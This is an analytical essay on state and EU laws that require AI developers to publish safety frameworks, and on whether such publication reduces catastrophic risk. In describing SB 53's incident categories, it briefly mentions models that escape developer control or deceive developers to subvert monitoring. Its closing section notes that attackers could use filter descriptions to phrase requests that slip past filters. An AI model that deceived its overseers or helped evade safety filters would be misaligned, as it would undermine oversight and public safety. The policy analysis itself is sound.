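# Whether Mandatory Publication of AI Safety Frameworks Reduces Catastrophic Risks

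## What developers must publish, and under which laws

Mandatory publication laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to publish their safety frameworks. These documents describe how a company assesses the catastrophic risks of its models, which test results trigger safeguards, and who decides. Companies began writing them voluntarily in 2023. California has required them since 1 January 2026 under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws whose main duties start in 2027 and 2028, and the European Union runs a related scheme in which most of the documents go to a regulator.

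The harms at issue are large and rare, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Supporters of the laws expect companies to make better plans and follow them if they have to publish them. Sceptics answer that the leading companies had already published frameworks, and that the laws set no minimum standard for what companies commit to in them.

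### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on if-then rules, under which a company must add safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a set level of dangerous ability. For example, a hypothetical company's framework might set the threshold at giving people with no training in biology substantial help towards making a dangerous virus. When a new model is almost ready for release, the company runs a trial in which one group of volunteers plans the work on paper with the model's help and another group has only an internet search. The volunteers with the model do far better, so the model has crossed the threshold. Before release, the company must now have a filter that reads conversations as they happen, blocks those about making pathogens, and holds up against testers paid to get round it. If the filter fails, the company must delay the release.

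Such a rule leaves open how much better counts as "far better", how long the testers get, and who may approve the release when the results are ambiguous. A company can settle these points in advance in its framework or leave them to executives, so two companies with the same rule may run very different tests.

The legal definition is looser than the example. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer must describe its thresholds and how it applies safeguards after assessing a model against them, but it chooses where to set the thresholds and how strong the safeguards must be.

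### From voluntary frameworks to SB 53

Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no government had the power to enforce. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

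California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, undergo yearly audits, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller models in sensitive settings might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then turned to academic experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report of June 2025 recommended transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

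Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of the bill to the expert report, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) and attributes the publication duties to amendments in the Assembly, the lower house. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented the law as a model for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", given the lack of a comprehensive federal framework.

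SB 1047 would have let the state argue in court that a developer should not have released a model. SB 53 contains no general rule against releasing a dangerous model. It lets the developer decide what risk to accept, but requires it to publish that decision and act accordingly.

### SB 53, duty by duty

The law covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

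"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause doesn't cover a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through a hospital's network, however much damage it does. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

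A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters. Several concern the if-then core:

- how the company defines its capability thresholds and tests models against them;
- how it applies safeguards in response to the results;
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
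- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

The rest cover the use of national and international standards, the criteria for updating the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of internal use. Internal use means a company's use of its own models, for instance to write code or do research, and its risks include a model getting round the company's oversight.

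Frontier developers must publish a transparency report on or before the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their frameworks. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a developer could truthfully report that none took part. A system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

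SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. When they materially modify a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer could operate under a looser rule for up to 30 days before outsiders learn of it. The law does not forbid loosening a rule or set a test that the justification must pass.

Developers may also redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

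A separate provision prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The provision is not limited to any one kind of document, so it also covers statements made outside the framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

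Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
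- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, this law would not require the developer to report it until the theft led to injury or death.

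The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

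Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

### What the public sees, and what only the state sees

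The public can read the framework, each material change with its justification, the transparency reports, and the developer's account of what it blacked out. A large frontier developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries, the incident reports and the reports of covered employees are all exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them. In the closing section of SB 53, the legislature justified the exemption by saying that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

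Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, and the Attorney General must send them one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not at which companies, so they could not use the reports to check any one company's framework against its record.

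Developers hold some material that they neither publish nor routinely send to the state. They keep the unredacted versions of their published documents, and SB 53 does not require them to file copies. They also keep the underlying test data, since the transparency report consists of summaries.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and, as a separate duty, to follow it. A company therefore breaks the law if it publishes a careful framework and then releases a model without a safeguard the framework named. Promises that were once voluntary can now lead to a penalty, though this depends on how they are worded. A court could recognise a breach of "We will not release the model until the filter has passed the test", but "We will consider appropriate mitigations" is hard to break. Outsiders can also see little of whether a company did what it wrote, and SB 53 provides for neither inspections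 nor audits.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a different kind of law from California's but ended close to it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum that complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The compromise replaced much of the bill's text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

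The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions and ten framework topics nearly word for word. The differences are small, but most give the state more control. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will run the system and must approve any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. The department can also write rules, so the duties may become more specific without a new statute. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. The new article has no whistleblower section.

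Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo a third-party audit, which California and New York do not. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

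In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information checks whether a developer does what it says. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy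 of the report.

This audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that fully followed a weak one would pass. The audit would still give outsiders something that no other state law provides, a view from someone who has seen the unredacted documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there will be few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors tend to lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers tend to lack audit experience or independence. Negotiators removed a similar requirement from an earlier version of New York's bill amid what NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls "heavy industry influence".

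In the European Union, the regulator may see a far fuller account of a model than the public does. The EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. One way to show compliance is to follow the EU Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to write a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They give both to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. They publish only summarised versions, and only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

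Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories have an easier path because the European Commission will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works towards consistent application of the Code, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order a recall.

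| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Main readers of the framework | Public | Public | Public and auditor | AI Office |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
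| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Proposals for federal preemption

Congress could preempt, or override, the state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. President Donald Trump sought the same goal through an executive order that December. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the order sets a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard and instructs the Department of Justice to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, which cannot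 cancel a state statute because only Congress or a court can do that.

Several proposals in Congress followed in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would create a single set of federal rules on disclosure, outside audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced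 AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that went beyond disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to take effect. A federal law that required audits and published frameworks would replace the state duties with a national one. A federal law that overrode the state rules without requiring any disclosure would make publication voluntary again, as it was before 2026.

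### What publication adds

The main difficulty in judging California's SB 53 is that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks as an industry best practice. California's lawmakers acknowledged this in the law's opening findings, but complained that not every developer reported consistently and in enough detail. New York's legislature adopted almost the same passage.

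A safeguard that appears in a framework published in 2026 is weak evidence that the law works, because the company may have installed it two years earlier to protect its reputation, to satisfy corporate customers or because its staff feared the consequences of leaving it out. The publication duty lowers catastrophic risk only if it leads a company to write a framework it would not otherwise have written, keep an expensive safeguard it would otherwise have quietly dropped, or repair a flaw that an outside reader found.

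On the day SB 53 made publication compulsory, it also made frameworks enforceable, required companies to report incidents and protected whistleblowers. If companies behaved more carefully from then on, any of these changes could be the cause. Legislators could have made most of them without compulsory publication, by requiring companies to file their frameworks with a state office and follow them, much as the European scheme does.

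Mandatory publication can be compared with two alternatives. Comparing it with the voluntary system of 2023 to 2025 would show what a legal requirement adds when most of the companies had already published. Comparing it with confidential filing to a regulator would show what public access adds when the state already has the framework and can enforce it. In both cases, the outcome is the probability of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. Longer or additional documents matter only to the extent that they change that probability.

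## Theory: how publication could lower risk, and how it could fail

Publication lowers catastrophic risk only if someone acts on what a company publishes. Depending on the mechanism, that person could be a prosecutor, a customer, a legislator, an employee, a manager inside the company or a competitor. These people know different things and have different reasons to act, so one mechanism can fail while another works.

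### Who has to act

Publication could lower risk most directly by holding a company to its own rules. Suppose a company has published a rule that it will not release a model until a filter has passed a certain test, and is then tempted to skip the test when a rival launches a model. Because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, its managers must weigh a possible lawsuit against the gain from an early release. The threat of a lawsuit is credible only if an outsider learns of the breach, the Attorney General decides to sue, and a judge finds the rule specific enough to enforce. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so it expects enforcement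 only in fairly egregious cases. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, a date that a California Assembly committee chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

Victims of a disaster could also sue. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a company which openly warns of catastrophe and promises certain precautions makes it easier for a plaintiff to claim that those precautions are what reasonable care requires, the test courts apply in negligence suits. A company that broke its own published rule would struggle to show that it had taken such care, and the damages could far exceed any fine under SB 53. But victims can sue only after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threatened payout falls furthest short of the harm in the largest catastrophes.

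Publishing frameworks could lower risk by putting companies' reputations at stake. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, predicts that companies will have stronger reasons to adopt good practices if outsiders can see who deviates from them. It calls the result a "race to the top". For this to happen, someone must read the frameworks side by side, identify the weakest, and then deprive that company of revenue or talent, for example by buying another model or refusing a job offer. Comparison is hard because frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A reader cannot easily tell whether one company's "substantial" help to an amateur virologist is more or less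 than another's "significant" help. Bommasani and colleagues were also predicting the effect of disclosure combined with third-party verification, and SB 53 includes only the disclosure.

Lawmakers could use published documents to decide whether they need stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they regulate AI early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. The guide presents SB 53 as a way to resolve this dilemma, since it makes companies produce evidence on which legislators can base later laws. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the harm of lacking such evidence with the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain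 or speculative.

Published frameworks can inform later legislation even if they are poor. A legislator who finds that every company has promised only to "consider" safeguards learns that the state may need a minimum standard. But this process is slow, and it fails if nobody in the legislature reads the documents or if Congress overrides the state. A transparency law could also give legislators an excuse not to regulate further. Bommasani and colleagues report that some scholars call this "transparency washing", which means pursuing disclosure without more substantial change.

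An employee who sees a company skip a test may be the first person able to act. Before SB 53, the law often gave that employee little protection. Many whistleblower rules protect only reports of illegal conduct, and, as Bommasani and colleagues observed, releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not be illegal. SB 53 made it illegal for large frontier developers, so an engineer can now point to a sentence in the framework and need not prove that the release was dangerous. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection, according to the California Legislature's analysis, so a tester from an outside firm cannot rely on it, even though that tester might be the first to see a filter fail. This mechanism depends more on the duty to comply than on publication, because it would work nearly as well if the company filed its framework confidentially, provided that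 staff could read it.

Writing a framework may improve a company's decisions even without outsiders' help. The company must decide who approves a release and on what evidence, and it can do this months before a finished model and a launch date add pressure. The benefit should be greatest for companies that had no framework before 2026. It disappears if a communications team writes the document and the engineers never read it. Confidential filing would require the same planning, but managers may take more care over a document that journalists and rivals will read.

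The last mechanism protects careful companies from their competitors. A company that delays a model to fix a filter may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. The analyses were exploratory and the players were not running companies, but the pattern suggests that people choose unsafe development partly because they see or fear that others are doing so. If rivals must publish their rules and follow them, a careful company has some assurance that it isn't the only one delaying models for safety.

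That assurance depends on how strict the rivals' rules are. ARI points out that SB 53 does not stop a large company from declaring, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A careful competitor would then know for certain that its rival was gaining an advantage by taking fewer precautions.

### Whether companies would publish without a law

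In economics, the unraveling argument implies that compulsory disclosure is unnecessary, because companies with anything good to report will report it and everyone will assume the worst about the rest. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the argument and the evidence against it.

In a simple example, five AI companies have safety levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. Customers know there is one company at each level but can't see which is which, and they will pay $1 million for each point of safety they expect.

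If all five companies stay silent, customers expect the average level of 3 and pay each company $3 million. The company at level 5 can earn $5 million by proving its level, so it does. The average among the remaining four is now 2.5, so the company at level 4 gains by publishing too. That leaves an average of 2, so the company at level 3 publishes. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the company at level 2 publishes. Only the company at level 1 stays silent, and customers correctly infer that it has the lowest level.

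If AI companies were in this position, they would have revealed everything relevant by 2025, and SB 53 would have added nothing. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions the result depends on, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality, that buyers will pay for any improvement, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Several of these assumptions do not hold for safety frameworks.

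The example also assumes that companies can prove what they publish. A company at level 5 profits from publishing because a company at level 1 cannot publish the same thing. But a framework mostly describes what a company intends to do, and readers cannot check whether the company follows through. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* calls what SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions". The company at level 1 could copy its best competitor's framework almost word for word, and customers would then learn little from either document.

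Few readers of a safety framework can reward a company for being safe or punish it for being unsafe. In the example, customers pay more for a safer company because they benefit from the safety. But a bank that buys a model to answer customers' questions gains almost nothing from the seller's safeguards against biological weapons, because nearly all the victims of an attack would be people unconnected to the bank. If customers like the bank pay nothing extra for safety, companies have no financial reason to prove how safe they are. The public would benefit most from the safeguards, but most members of the public don't negotiate with AI companies.

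Companies also don't fully know how safe they are. Bommasani and colleagues think developers alone can't adequately understand the risks of a new technology that is spreading so fast. As *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises, the economist Ronald Dye showed that if some sellers don't know their own quality, those with bad results can keep quiet and pass for sellers with no results. In the same way, someone who finds no figure for how much a model helps with pathogens can't tell whether the company got an alarming result or never ran the test.

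CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that one reason firms withhold information is that they are unsure what their audience wants. Suppose a company announces that its new model came close to a biological capability threshold. Investors may take this as a sign of a powerful product, while a hospital may decide to buy elsewhere and a legislator may call for a hearing. A company that cannot predict how these reactions will balance out has a reason to say nothing.

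Even without these complications, people trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game very close to the example above. A computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, who could report it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, the first player should report every number above 1, and the second should guess 1 when the first stays silent. Over 45 rounds, in which people played both roles, they withheld numbers more often than the theory predicts and guessed too high when no number was reported.

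Guesses improved and players disclosed more when the researchers told them how often people with each number had stayed silent. Telling them the average of the disclosed numbers had no effect. This suggests that publishing how often AI companies with good and bad test results report them would help, but someone would first have to know the unreported results.

Since the unraveling argument fails here, companies may well have withheld useful information before 2026, and a law could make them publish some of it. But two of the reasons the argument fails also limit what a law can do. A company that must publish can still make claims that readers can't verify, and a bank that had no reason to pay for safety when publication was voluntary still has none.

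Mandatory publication can also have side effects. Dranove and Jin cite models in which a company that must disclose its findings looks for fewer of them, as when a drug maker limits its studies of side effects. SB 53 leaves room for this because a large frontier developer must summarise the assessments it carries out under its framework, and the framework determines what it assesses. A company that commits to fewer tests will have fewer awkward results to publish. Dranove and Jin also describe models in which firms improve the aspects of quality they must report and neglect the others. An AI company might strengthen its defences against the harms in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk while spending less on preventing other harms, such as hacking by criminals who direct a model step by step.

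### Why a vague promise may be safer than a precise one

The duty to follow a published framework gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a lawyer reviews two drafts. The first commits the company to 200 hours of outside testing before each release and to delaying any model that fails. The second commits it to "appropriate testing, taking all relevant factors into account". The company would risk breaking the law with every release under the first draft, but with hardly any under the second. If outsiders praise the first draft only slightly more, the lawyer will recommend the second.

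*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that a framework can hold a company to specific commitments or record its experiments with managing risks that nobody yet understands well. Wording that leaves room for discretion suits experiments but limits what anyone can enforce. The study found that current frameworks are closer to records of experiments.

The fine alone gives a company little reason to keep a precise promise. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If it skips a promised test to release a model four weeks early, and the release raises its revenue by 5% during those weeks, it takes in about $77 million more. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so if the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering and proving the breach, the expected penalty is $100,000. The legislature cut the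 maximum from $10 million before passing the bill; the higher maximum would have made the expected penalty $1 million. A court might count several violations, since the law doesn't specify whether a month without a promised safeguard is one violation or many. But the company would have to be certain of receiving about 77 maximum fines for the penalties to equal the extra revenue.

This sum also weakens the argument about vagueness, because a company that hardly fears the fine has little reason to write vaguely to avoid it. Breaking a precise promise would hurt the company more through negligence suits after an accident, the loss of cautious corporate customers and the anger of its own researchers. These consequences make a precise promise more effective, but they also give the company's lawyers a stronger reason to keep such promises out of the framework. Raising the fine would have the same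 two effects unless the law also required precision.

The ban on misleading statements may similarly encourage silence. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong suggested that a company's safest course may be to avoid mentioning catastrophic risk at all in interviews and posts. *No news is good news*, a finance theory paper, offers some support. It models firms that fear lawsuits and finds that when investors expect bad news to come out, they reward a firm that reports nothing. A firm with something to hide can stay silent too. SB 53 prevents complete silence by requiring large frontier developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports. But it doesn't require the blog posts, research papers and interviews from which outsiders have learned much about these companies, and a cautious legal department could cut back on those.

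Defenders of the law have three replies. One is that a company must address all ten topics, so it cannot simply omit its thresholds or its response to incidents. But it can still cover a topic in a sentence that commits it to nothing. New York's stricter wording gives its new office a stronger basis for rejecting such a sentence.

Another reply is that the ban on misleading statements makes it harder to combine a vague framework with strong advertising. A company takes a legal risk if it tells customers that it tests every model rigorously when it does not. The size of this effect is uncertain because the good-faith exemption, a late amendment according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, may cover a company that sincerely overrates its own testing.

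The remaining reply is that peer pressure could discourage evasive documents. If one company publishes numerical thresholds and names its decision-makers, a competitor's evasive document looks worse, and journalists can compare the two. This requires at least one leading company to go first and accept the legal exposure that comes with precision. Peer pressure can also weaken commitments, because once one company replaces a firm commitment with a flexible one and suffers no visible loss, its competitors have less reason to keep their own firm commitments.

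Companies can also have an honest reason for flexible wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessments. If crossing a threshold automatically stops a release worth tens of millions of dollars, the staff who interpret an ambiguous test will feel pressure to conclude that the model fell just short. A rule that lets them report the ambiguity and recommend a partial safeguard might produce more truthful assessments. But readers can't tell whether a company chose vague wording for this reason or to avoid liability.

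### Whether knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous

In an early model of AI development, more information led to less caution, the opposite of what the mechanisms so far assume. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad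 as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues compared outcomes when teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's.

When teams know each other's capabilities, a close race becomes far more dangerous and an uneven one safer. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/2, so a leader with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If each also knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its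 own safety level and overtake. If the runner-up's capability is 1.4, the lead is 0.1, so the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the runner-up's capability is 0.4, the lead is 1.1, so the leader chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

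| | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters less (μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in both rows under complete ignorance, but companies that test their own models cannot be completely ignorant. The comparison closest to a real policy choice is between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on the circumstances. Risk is 9 percentage points higher with public knowledge than with private knowledge in the first row, and 14 points lower in the second.

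The result is only indirectly relevant to SB 53. In the theoretical model, the dangerous information is how capable rivals are, whereas a framework describes the precautions they take. Transparency reports do reveal something about capability, since they summarise tests of what an AI model can do, but rivals can usually learn more by using the released model. Information about unreleased AI models that a company uses internally is more sensitive, and SB 53 keeps assessments of those models out of public view.

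The model also leaves out most of what the law is meant to change. Its teams run one race with one winner, cannot make binding promises, and face no penalty for carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might escape the dangerous equilibrium through agreements, and they warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust agreements depend on. A law that required every company to publish and maintain a minimum level of precautions would be such an agreement, enforced by the state. SB 53 requires publication and provides for enforcement, but it lets each company choose its own level of precautions.

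A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology, so the highest score no longer always wins. A state's chance of winning still rises with its lead, but how steeply depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1 after accounting for precautions, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1 and about 99% of the time if m is 50. The model of Armstrong and colleagues corresponds to the case in which m is infinite.

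Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so a state gains little by cutting precautions to win a narrow lead. The calming effect of learning that a rival is far behind then outweighs the danger of learning that it is close. They cite the race for the atomic bomb, in which uncertainty about Germany's progress encouraged the United States to hurry. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

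The result that applies to AI companies depends on what they expect to win. If they sell competing AI models side by side and regularly overtake one another, the race has low decisiveness and public information should help. If the first company to automate its own research could gain a lead that nobody else could close, decisiveness would be high and news of a close rival could be dangerous. Neither theoretical model estimates the real value of m, so they show that publication could increase risk, but not whether it does.

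### What attackers could learn

People with bad intentions can also read published safety documents. Someone could use a detailed description of a filter to phrase requests that it misses. A would-be poisoner could learn from test results which company's model gives the most useful help, and a foreign intelligence service could use a description of how a company guards its model weights to decide where to begin an attack.

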